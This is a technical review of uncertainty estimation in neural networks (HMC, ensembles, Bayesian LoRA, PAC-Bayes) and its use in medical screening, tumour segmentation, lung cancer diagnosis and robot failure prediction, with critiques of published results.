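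The simplest case of the failure involves pixels near the edge of an MNIST image, which are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value 0, so its weight is always multiplied by 0 and never affects a training prediction. The weight's posterior is therefore the same as its prior, which had a standard deviation of 0.1 in these experiments. If noise changes 100 such pixels from 0 to 1, a hidden unit receives the sum of 100 random weights, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. This can obscure the signal from the digit itself. In the single network, the penalty has pushed these weights towards zero, so the noise has little effect.

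In a linear model, the random contributions would cancel out on average and the averaged prediction would equal the single best network's, but in a neural network they do not cancel because each hidden unit applies a nonlinear function to its input.

Izmailov and colleagues prove that the problem with black pixels also arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are always equal in the training images, the difference between their weights stays at its prior, and noise that makes the pixels unequal lets that difference affect the prediction. When they added noise only along the 50 directions in which MNIST images vary least, HMC's accuracy fell, while the single network's hardly changed. A convolutional network looks at small patches, so its robustness depends on which combinations of pixels stay constant within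 a patch. Moving the whole digit sideways leaves the patches much the same, and HMC performed well under that shift.

The table shows the accuracy of a fully connected network on MNIST. (The published heading for the clean images is "CIFAR-10", evidently a mistake.)

| Test images | Single network | Mean-field variational | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
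| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Outlines only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

Mean-field inference does better than HMC here because it approximates the posterior less accurately. As the example with two equal inputs showed, treating the weights as independent understates the uncertainty about combinations of weights that the training data never test. That would be a flaw in a system meant to flag unfamiliar cases, but it also reduces random noise in the predictions. Some noise can remain, because under a mean-field Q the weight of a single black pixel can still return to its prior.

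People can still recognise many of these digits easily, so HMC's nearly complete uncertainty about them is not reasonable, even if a network ought to be uncertain about images unlike its training data. HMC fails mainly on accuracy. Averaged over the distortions of CIFAR-10, its log-likelihood and ECE were still better than the single network's, though much worse than the ensemble's when the distortions were strong.

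The same mechanism can reduce accuracy even without any shift when there are very few training cases, because many combinations of inputs then happen to stay constant in the training data. With 50 training digits, HMC's accuracy was 53.4% and the single network's was 66.4%, but with 1,000 digits they were practically equal. These results count against the common argument that Bayesian methods are most useful when data are scarce.

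### Changing the prior

Neither heavier-tailed priors nor a cold posterior solved the problem. Cooling to T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but made accuracy worse on brightened and striped digits. Izmailov and colleagues therefore designed a prior for the first layer, called EmpCov, that allows little variation in directions where the training inputs do not vary:

covariance of the weights into each hidden unit = α × covariance of the inputs + ε × identity matrix

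Here α sets the overall width and ε is a small positive number. For a pixel that is always black, the first term is zero, so the prior keeps that pixel's weight close to zero and noise in the pixel has little effect.

For a convolutional network on MNIST, the EmpCov prior raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise, and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. On CIFAR-10, it brought HMC's log-likelihood and ECE under shift to about the ensemble's level. It helped little with the fog and brightness corruptions on MNIST, which add roughly the same amount to every pixel. A convolutional filter responds to such a change in proportion to the sum of its weights, so Izmailov and colleagues tried a second prior that favours filters whose weights sum to zero. This prior greatly improved accuracy under fog and brightness but did not help with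 Gaussian noise.

Each prior thus helps with the kind of shift it was designed for. EmpCov did not help when the training images contained ten pixels that gave away the label but were missing from the test images. With a fully connected network, it lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. EmpCov also depends on the training images, though not on their labels, so anyone using it as the prior P in a standard PAC-Bayes bound would have to estimate the covariance from separate images.

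### Are ensembles better than one larger network?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) agree that an ensemble performs better than its individual members. They dispute the usual explanation that the members disagree more on unfamiliar images, and that this disagreement provides a warning no single network could.

Abe and colleagues split an ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members and the variance between their predictions. The variance was higher on shifted images, as expected, but the members were also less certain individually. Among images on which the members were equally uncertain, the variance was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images. Disagreement therefore added little information, beyond the members' average uncertainty, about whether an image came from a new source. Exact Bayesian inference produces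 extra variance on shifted data in this comparison, so they advise against treating ensemble members as draws from the posterior.

They then compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with one wider network of about the same quality. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected set of similar images. Both also improved on a single small network's predictions for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

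Finally, they plotted performance on shifted data against performance on familiar data for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. For accuracy, the single networks fell close to a straight line, and ensembles fell on the same line. An ensemble's accuracy gain under shift was therefore only as large as its higher accuracy on familiar images would predict. The same pattern held for NLL and the Brier score, and for Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of differently designed networks.

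This does not necessarily contradict Ovadia and colleagues' finding that wider networks did not match their ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues only doubled the width, whereas Abe and colleagues looked for single networks that already performed as well as the ensemble on familiar data. Such networks can be hard to find, and Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network. Their comparison holds performance fixed, not computation, so it does not show which option needs less computation. The shifted datasets contained the same classes as the training data, so the results are less informative about recognising a disease that was never in the training set.

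### The ECE as a yardstick

The ECE can give a misleading ranking even on a large test set. In the ImageNet results above, Monte Carlo dropout has the second-best ECE of the six methods but the second-worst NLL. Its Brier score is also worse than the plain network's, at 0.754 against 0.733. Dropout's confidence is closer to its accuracy on average than the plain network's is, but its probabilities are less informative overall.

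Abe and colleagues also found little correlation across single networks between the ECE on familiar data and the ECE on shifted data, so they could not use the ECE in their comparison. A related measure, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy before averaging, was much more consistent on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the networks fell into two groups on this measure, one well calibrated under shift and the other badly calibrated. By this measure, too, ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single networks that were equally well calibrated on familiar data.

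Some published ECE values are too small to take literally. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which describes a software library for comparing uncertainty methods, reports an ECE of 0.01% for a temperature-scaled ensemble on ImageNet. With 50,000 test images and the usual 15 bins or so, sampling noise alone would give even a perfectly calibrated network an ECE of a few tenths of a percent. The intended figure is probably 0.01, or 1%.

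### Vision transformers

The networks in that benchmark are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The developers trained the same transformer three times, first on a larger collection of images and then on ImageNet. The ensemble of three classified 82.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 80.7% for a single network, and had the best NLL, 0.65. Temperature scaling still improved the ensemble's calibration further. The scaled ensemble could answer 67.9% of the images with a 5% error rate, or 80% of them with an 8.5% error rate. These gains took three times the computation. The comparison included only ensembles and single networks, not variational or Laplace methods.

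*Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests variational inference on a residual network with 43 million weights and a vision transformer with 305 million. It fits a mean-field Gaussian using a different objective from the ELBO. On both networks, the new method had lower test errors and better uncertainty scores than Monte Carlo dropout, a minibatch sampler and the Laplace approximation. Two other variational methods broke down numerically. The result shows that variational inference can work on large image classifiers, which Ovadia and colleagues had struggled to achieve. But the comparison comes from the method's own developers, and it covers only other approximate Bayesian methods, so it does not show an advantage over temperature scaling or a deep ensemble.

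The overall findings have changed little since 2019. The July 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* reports that recalibration after training takes almost no extra computation and is hard to beat on familiar data, but degrades under shift. It also reports that deep ensembles are well calibrated and good at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Language models with Bayesian adapters

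Putting a distribution over every weight of a large language model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) offers a smaller target. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction:

new weights = W + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, but with r = 8, A and B together have only 65,536. Engineers train only these weights, often on a few thousand examples, and the resulting model tends to be overconfident. A Bayesian adapter puts a distribution over A and B and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

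*BaRA* (2026) outlines the main Bayesian versions of LoRA. Laplace-LoRA applies a Laplace approximation to the adapter's weights. BLoB learns the means and covariances together during fine-tuning, as in Bayes by Backprop, and ScalaBL applies variational inference to an even smaller set of numbers. BaRA lets the effective rank r vary with the input. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) argues that most Bayesian adapters add considerable computation, which defeats the purpose of LoRA. Its method models uncertainty only about which of the r components to use.

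*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports reductions of up to 84% in ECE and up to 76% in NLL, with competitive accuracy, on models with 7 to 30 billion weights. The method adds about 420,000 parameters, and training takes about 1.2 times as much compute as ordinary LoRA. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) adds noise that depends on the input, and reports better accuracy as well as good calibration. In one test, which involved predicting an electronic property of porous crystals, its uncertainty estimates tracked the model's errors more closely than those of an ensemble of LoRA models. This result is weak evidence about classification because the task was so different.

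A large fall in ECE does not by itself show that weight uncertainty was needed, because temperature scaling, which fits a single number, cut the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network by 92%. The tasks differ, but overconfidence after fine-tuning on little data is the kind of error that temperature scaling corrects well. The "up to 84%" figure is the best case, not the average.

A fair test would compare Bayesian adapters with an ordinary adapter whose temperature is fitted on held-out data, and with an ensemble of ordinary adapters that uses the same total computation, including any averaging at prediction time. It would also use shifted data, where a single temperature is least reliable. The developers' own results don't show whether Bayesian adapters would still perform better.

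### Are networks trained on PAC-Bayes bounds calibrated?

There is very little evidence on this question. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reported their networks' error rates, losses and certificates, but not the ECE. Their only check of uncertainty was the visual one on MNIST digits.

Their published losses give indirect evidence about calibration. On CIFAR-10, the 15-layer randomised predictor trained on the quadratic bound with a learned prior had an error rate of 14.6% and, after undoing their rescaling, an NLL of 0.64. An ordinary network of the same design had a slightly lower error rate, 14.1%, but an NLL of 1.10. The same pattern appears in all five designs they tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A classifier that makes more mistakes but has a lower NLL must be either better calibrated or better at giving low confidence to its mistakes.

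This is weak support for training on a bound. When the prior is learned, Q stays close to it, so the results may be due mostly to how the prior was trained. The figures for networks with fixed weights are also doubtful. A wrong prediction always has an NLL of at least 0.69 nats, since the correct label can have a probability of at most one half. One of the fixed-weight MNIST networks has an error rate of 1.05%, so its average NLL must be at least 0.007, but the published figure corresponds to about half that.

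A prior centred on random weights might instead lead to underconfidence. Because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues rescaled the NLL, the KL term in the bound of Thiemann and colleagues with λ = 1 has 11.5 times the weight it has in the ELBO. This keeps Q wide, and averaging over many very different networks lowers confidence. Mean-field networks already tend to be underconfident on ordinary cases even at the KL term's normal weight.

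*Uncertainty Estimation and Generalization Bounds for Modern Deep Learning* (Ortega Andrés, 2026) covers both uncertainty estimation and PAC-Bayesian bounds, but largely separately. The thesis presents two methods that add uncertainty estimates to a network after ordinary training, one based on the Laplace approximation and the other on Gaussian processes, and reports that both are well calibrated on large tasks. Its PAC-Bayesian work addresses why networks generalise.

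Measuring the calibration of a bound-trained network would take little extra effort, since its ECE could be computed on the same test images as its error rate. If the probabilities were poorly calibrated, temperature scaling could adjust them without affecting the randomised predictor's certificate, because it doesn't change the label predicted by any network drawn from Q.

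## Evidence from medical and other high-stakes classification

Diabetic retinopathy screening is a good test of weight uncertainty. Several large collections of retinal photographs from different countries are public, and a clinic can send photographs with uncertain predictions to an ophthalmologist.

### Referring the most doubtful photographs

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained a network with dropout on 35,126 eye photographs from a public competition and tested it on 53,576 others. They used Monte Carlo dropout, taking the average of the sampled probabilities as the diagnosis and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. For example, the network misclassified one healthy eye as diseased with an average probability of 0.68, but the standard deviation of 0.27 was high enough to mark the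 case as doubtful.

When the task was to detect any retinopathy, even mild, the network was right about 87% of the time. Referring the 20% of photographs with the most uncertain predictions raised accuracy on the rest to about 90%. Of 1,000 photographs, the 200 referred would therefore include about 50 of the 130 mistakes, compared with 26 if chosen at random. The network would have classified the other 150 or so correctly, so most of the referrals would be unnecessary.

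Detecting moderate or worse disease matters more in practice, because under international guidelines those patients go to a specialist. Leibig and colleagues measured performance on this task by the area under the curve (AUC). If one ill and one healthy patient are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the network gives the ill patient the higher probability of disease. The dropout network's AUC was 92.7% on all photographs and 95.6% after it referred 30% of them. A network from a successful competition entry reached 94.7% with no referrals, which the dropout network matched only after referring 20%. A better classifier can therefore help as much as a good measure of uncertainty, although the competition network had the advantage of seeing both of a patient's eyes.

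Referral also raised the AUC on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs, from 95.5% to 97.8%. Leibig and colleagues concluded that their method was robust to the change of source.

### A new country and more severe disease

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, found that this robustness depends on what changes between training and testing. They trained 50-layer residual networks to detect moderate or worse disease on EyePACS, the American collection behind the competition. For the "country shift", they tested the networks on 2,929 photographs from APTOS, an Indian collection with different patients, different cameras and noisier images. For the "severity shift", they trained new networks on photographs with at most moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 photographs of severe or proliferative disease.

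The comparison included several variational methods. Function-space variational inference puts the prior on the network's outputs instead of its weights, and in this comparison only the last layer had uncertain weights. The rank-1 method keeps one fixed weight matrix per layer and multiplies it by random factors for each row and column. Band and colleagues also tested every method as an ensemble of three networks. They tuned all the methods on American photographs only, as developers must when they don't know where hospitals will use their system.

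The table shows accuracy under the country shift, first on all photographs and then on the half that remained after each method referred its most uncertain cases.

| Method | US, all | US, after referring half | India, all | India, after referring half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| Mean-field variational | 85.7% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| Function-space variational | 89.8% | 96.4% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
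| Rank-1 variational | 87.7% | 95.3% | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 87.8% | 95.4% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 91.6% | 97.8% | 87.6% | 88.0% |

On 1,000 American photographs, the network with Monte Carlo dropout made 91 mistakes, and 78 of them were in the half referred as most uncertain. On 1,000 Indian photographs it made 132 mistakes, and the referred half contained only about 72, compared with the 66 expected from referring half at random. The network's accuracy was only four percentage points lower on the Indian photographs, but its uncertainty was almost useless for choosing which of them to refer.

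Mean-field inference had the lowest accuracy in the table on American photographs, but when it referred half of the Indian ones, that half contained about 119 of the 159 mistakes it made per 1,000 photographs. When the ensemble of mean-field networks referred 70% of the Indian photographs, it classified 94.0% of the rest correctly. The ensemble of dropout networks classified 87.7% correctly at the same referral rate, practically the same as without any referrals.

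Under the severity shift, by contrast, Monte Carlo dropout did better than the ordinary network. It made no mistakes on the remaining photographs after referring about half of them, while the ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to achieve the same. The other variational methods did worse than the ordinary network. A clinic could not have chosen the best method without knowing which kind of shift to expect.

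Every patient in the severity test was ill, so every mistake was a missed case of serious disease. The ordinary, mean-field and rank-1 networks gave low uncertainty to many of these mistakes, so referring uncertain cases would not have caught them.

### How the usual measure hid the problem

Before any referral, every method had a higher AUC but lower accuracy on the Indian photographs than on the American ones. This is possible because AUC depends only on how the network ranks patients, while accuracy also depends on the threshold. Britain's National Health Service sets a minimum standard of catching 85% of ill patients and clearing 80% of healthy ones. Nearly all the methods met this standard on the Indian photographs, but only the dropout methods met it on the American ones. From these results alone, a hospital could conclude that the systems worked better in India.

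However, most of the methods' AUCs fell once they began referring photographs. The ordinary network's AUC dropped from 92.2% to 80.1% after it referred half of the Indian photographs, and to 55.4% after it referred 70%. Its accuracy hardly changed, going from 86.2% to 87.6% and then to 85.4%, so Band and colleagues go too far in concluding that referring by uncertainty actively harmed performance.

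Both results would make sense if the network called nearly all of the last 30% healthy and was wrong about 15% of them. It would then have given all of these patients probabilities of disease close to zero, and the AUC would measure only how well it ranked them within that narrow range. The low AUC would mostly be a side effect of which photographs remain, but about one in seven of the patients the network was most confident in clearing would have been ill.

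The same side effect may have influenced an earlier conclusion by Leibig and colleagues, who compared methods by AUC and reported that referral by ordinary softmax confidence did not improve results consistently. In the American test of Band and colleagues, the half of cases that the ordinary network referred contained 82% of its mistakes, compared with 86% for Monte Carlo dropout. So dropout had only a small advantage for choosing referrals when the source of the photographs stayed the same.

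Band and colleagues fixed the share of photographs to refer. A clinic would more likely fix an uncertainty threshold in advance, so the share referred would depend on the photographs. A new camera that made every image noisier could lead to more referrals than ophthalmologists could handle, while a camera that made the network falsely confident would lead to hardly any referrals.

### Retinopathy studies since the benchmark

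Later studies often report much higher accuracy. Akram, Adnan and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware diabetic retinopathy detection using deep learning enhanced by Bayesian approaches*, report 97.68% with Monte Carlo dropout and 94.23% with mean-field variational inference, using APTOS and another public collection, DDR. However, the review *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025) found dozens of papers with accuracies above 90% on APTOS, but poor results when networks were applied to Messidor or DDR. APTOS has only 3,662 labelled photographs, and the review attributes many of the accuracies above 97% to overfitting.

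*Not Just How Much, But Where* applies the low-rank method of Toure and Stephens to 39,970 photographs from three collections, averaging predictions over 30 draws of the weights. It divides epistemic uncertainty among the grades, because doubt about whether a patient has sight-threatening disease matters more than doubt between two mild grades. The network chose the correct grade, out of four, 80% of the time. Its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and large errors are penalised most. Because the study pools its three collections, it is closer to Band and colleagues' test on American data than to their test on Indian data.

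Other researchers add uncertainty only at the end of a large pretrained network, which requires far less computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) uses RETFound, a network pretrained on retinal images, to turn each photograph into 1,024 numbers, then trains ordinary and Bayesian last layers on those numbers. It also tests a classifier trained on APTOS on images from DDR without retraining, the kind of test that exposed the failures in 2022. Such a test is important here because the last-layer methods in the study by Ovadia and colleagues mostly did no better than a plain network on distorted images.

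Hasan and colleagues chose conformal prediction over approximate Bayesian methods for grading retinopathy because the Bayesian methods, even when they improve calibration, do not guarantee how often a set of possible grades will contain the right one.

### Brain tumours: accurate outlines with unreliable margins

Doctors often monitor a meningioma, the most common primary brain tumour, by scanning it repeatedly to see whether it grows. Software can outline the tumour and calculate its volume. If the measured volume rises from 10.0 to 10.8 cubic centimetres, the doctor needs to know whether the tumour has grown or the outline is imprecise.

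Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, trained two ensembles of five evidential networks each on 1,655 scans from 788 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. One ensemble used a single network design, and the other combined three. For each small cube of a scan, the networks output a distribution over the probability that it contains tumour. Neither ensemble puts a distribution over the weights.

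To get a range for the volume, the researchers drew 1,000 probabilities for each cube. The lower volume counts only cubes whose probability was above one half in at least 97.5% of the draws. The upper volume counts every cube whose probability was above one half in at least 2.5% of the draws. They call the result a 95% interval, but this method doesn't ensure that the interval contains the true volume 95% of the time, so its coverage has to be measured.

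The table shows how often the interval contained the volume outlined by specialists, on 68 test scans from San Francisco and on scans of 353 patients from Duke University.

| Method | San Francisco | Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with three designs | 93% | 72.8% |
| Ensemble with one design | 87% | 60.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, two settings | 66% and 72% | 17.6% to 20.7% |

The difference between the two ensembles in San Francisco amounts to about four scans, so the Duke figures are better evidence that mixing designs helps, and of how badly the intervals can fail. The outlines were about as accurate at Duke as in San Francisco. Their median Dice score at Duke was 0.92 or 0.93 for all the methods, where 1 means complete overlap with the specialists' outlines. Yet the dropout intervals there missed the true volume for about four in five patients, which a hospital could not have detected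 by checking only the outlines.

Software had removed the skull from the Duke images but not from the San Francisco test images, which may explain part of the drop. Such differences between hospitals are common. An interval that is too narrow can also make a random difference between two scans look like growth and lead to unnecessary treatment.

Guennoun and colleagues consider a single interval more practical for clinics than separate maps of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but they did not test whether doctors made better decisions with the intervals.

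### Lung cancer: declining to answer

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer on microscope slides. Its main network has fixed weights, but its last layer is a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows as an image gets further from the training images. Conformal prediction then returns one cancer type or both. If it returns both, the system gives no diagnosis and a pathologist decides.

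On slides from the archive used for training, the Gaussian-process network diagnosed 87.5% of test patients correctly, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary network. It also outperformed a network with a variational last layer. Monte Carlo dropout did about as well as the ordinary network and took five times as long as the Gaussian process. Each slide consists of many small tiles, and many of these show no features that distinguish the two cancers. Removing the ambiguous tiles was a simpler change that helped about as much, raising accuracy by another 2.8% on this archive and by 8.1% on a second one.

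With a coverage target of 95%, the full system gave no diagnosis for about 15 patients and made fewer than 4 wrong diagnoses, compared with 14 for the ordinary network. This is a good trade-off because pathologists would review about three patients for every two mistakes avoided.

A stricter target produced far fewer single answers. With 99% coverage and no tile removal, the error rate among answered cases fell from about 12.5% to 1.9%, but the published figures imply that only about 37 of roughly 90 test patients got a single, correct answer. Pathologists would have had to diagnose most of the others.

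Zhang and colleagues also mixed in an equal number of slides without cancer, as might happen if a laboratory submitted the wrong tissue. Coverage fell from about 95% to 47.7%. Conformal prediction cannot add a missing label, and neither of the two available labels is right for a cancer-free slide, so coverage could not exceed 50%.

TRUECAM therefore screens out unfamiliar slides first. With one of the networks, a filter that rejected 98% of the healthy slides restored coverage to 93.1%, but it also rejected 13.1% of the cancer slides. For detecting unfamiliar slides, the Gaussian-process uncertainty was worse than ordinary class probabilities with this network, but better with two larger pretrained networks. Zhang and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen in testing may not work on the unfamiliar slides a hospital encounters. They did not test the system with pathologists making the final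 decisions.

### Do people make better decisions with the scores?

Calculations of accuracy after referral usually leave out the doctor, who may trust the computer too much on the cases it answers.

*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* measured how well radiologists decided which women to recall for further tests. Their AUC was 83.0% without help and 84.0% when they saw the AI's interpretation. In a scenario that used the AI's opinion only in uncertain cases, it was 0.3 percentage points higher, at 84.3%. The AI alone reached 85.9%, so the radiologists who saw its interpretations would have done better by adopting them.

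A system's record on similar cases may be more helpful to users than its overall accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, reports a controlled study in which 272 participants saw an AI's performance described in one of five ways. Showing how the AI had performed on similar past cases improved participants' decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not. The participants did not report understanding the system any better.

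A PAC-Bayes certificate is also a statement about overall accuracy, so Wang's result suggests that showing it beside each diagnosis would not help the doctor. The study did not test Bayesian uncertainty scores, so a good one might still help in the same way as a record of similar cases.

### Certificates for robots

Robotics suits PAC-Bayes theory better than medicine does in one respect, which is that the assumption of independent cases is easy to satisfy. An engineer can use a simulator to generate thousands of training environments from one known distribution. Each case is an environment, such as a room full of obstacles, and the loss records whether the robot failed in it.

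Alec Farid, Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues used this approach in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*. They trained networks to watch the camera images of a drone or a robot arm and warn of an approaching crash or a failed grasp. PAC-Bayes bounds gave upper limits on the rates of missed failures and false alarms, and the observed error rates were close to those limits. They tested the predictors in simulation and on real machines.

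The engineer still has to show that real rooms resemble the simulated ones. If the simulator never produces glass doors, the certificate gives no bound on how often the drone will fly into one.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators can require tests in the setting where a product will be used. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, IDx-DR became the first AI device cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration to detect diabetic retinopathy autonomously in April 2018. Its main trial had 900 participants at 10 primary-care sites. The system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly ruled it out in 90.7% of the others.

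Such a trial is a held-out test, so the simple bounds for held-out data apply. If 200 participants had the disease, the Chernoff bound would show with 95% confidence that the system catches at least about 81% of such patients. For a subgroup with only 20 ill participants and the same observed miss rate, the lower bound would be about 63%. A PAC-Bayes certificate computed on an archive of training photographs could not replace the trial, because it would apply to photographs from the archive's source, not to those taken in the clinics.

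In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, test data should be independent of the training data, and study participants should represent the intended patients. Developers should also consider important subgroups, assess the performance of the human and the AI together, and monitor systems after deployment. They can do all of this for a network with ordinary fixed weights.

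Even in a successful trial, a specificity of 90.7% means that about 93 of every 1,000 patients without the disease still get a referral. *Beyond the Model* notes that requiring a high detection rate can cause hundreds or thousands of unnecessary referrals in a mass screening campaign, and referring uncertain cases adds to them. The Croatian roadmap notes that most evidence on AI screening concerns diagnostic accuracy, not whether patients end up with better sight.

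Monitoring has to include the cases that the system does not refer, because its confident mistakes are among them. When Band and colleagues' dropout network refers half of the photographs, doctors who reread a random 100 of the rest would expect to find about 3 mistakes in the American collection and 12 in the Indian one.
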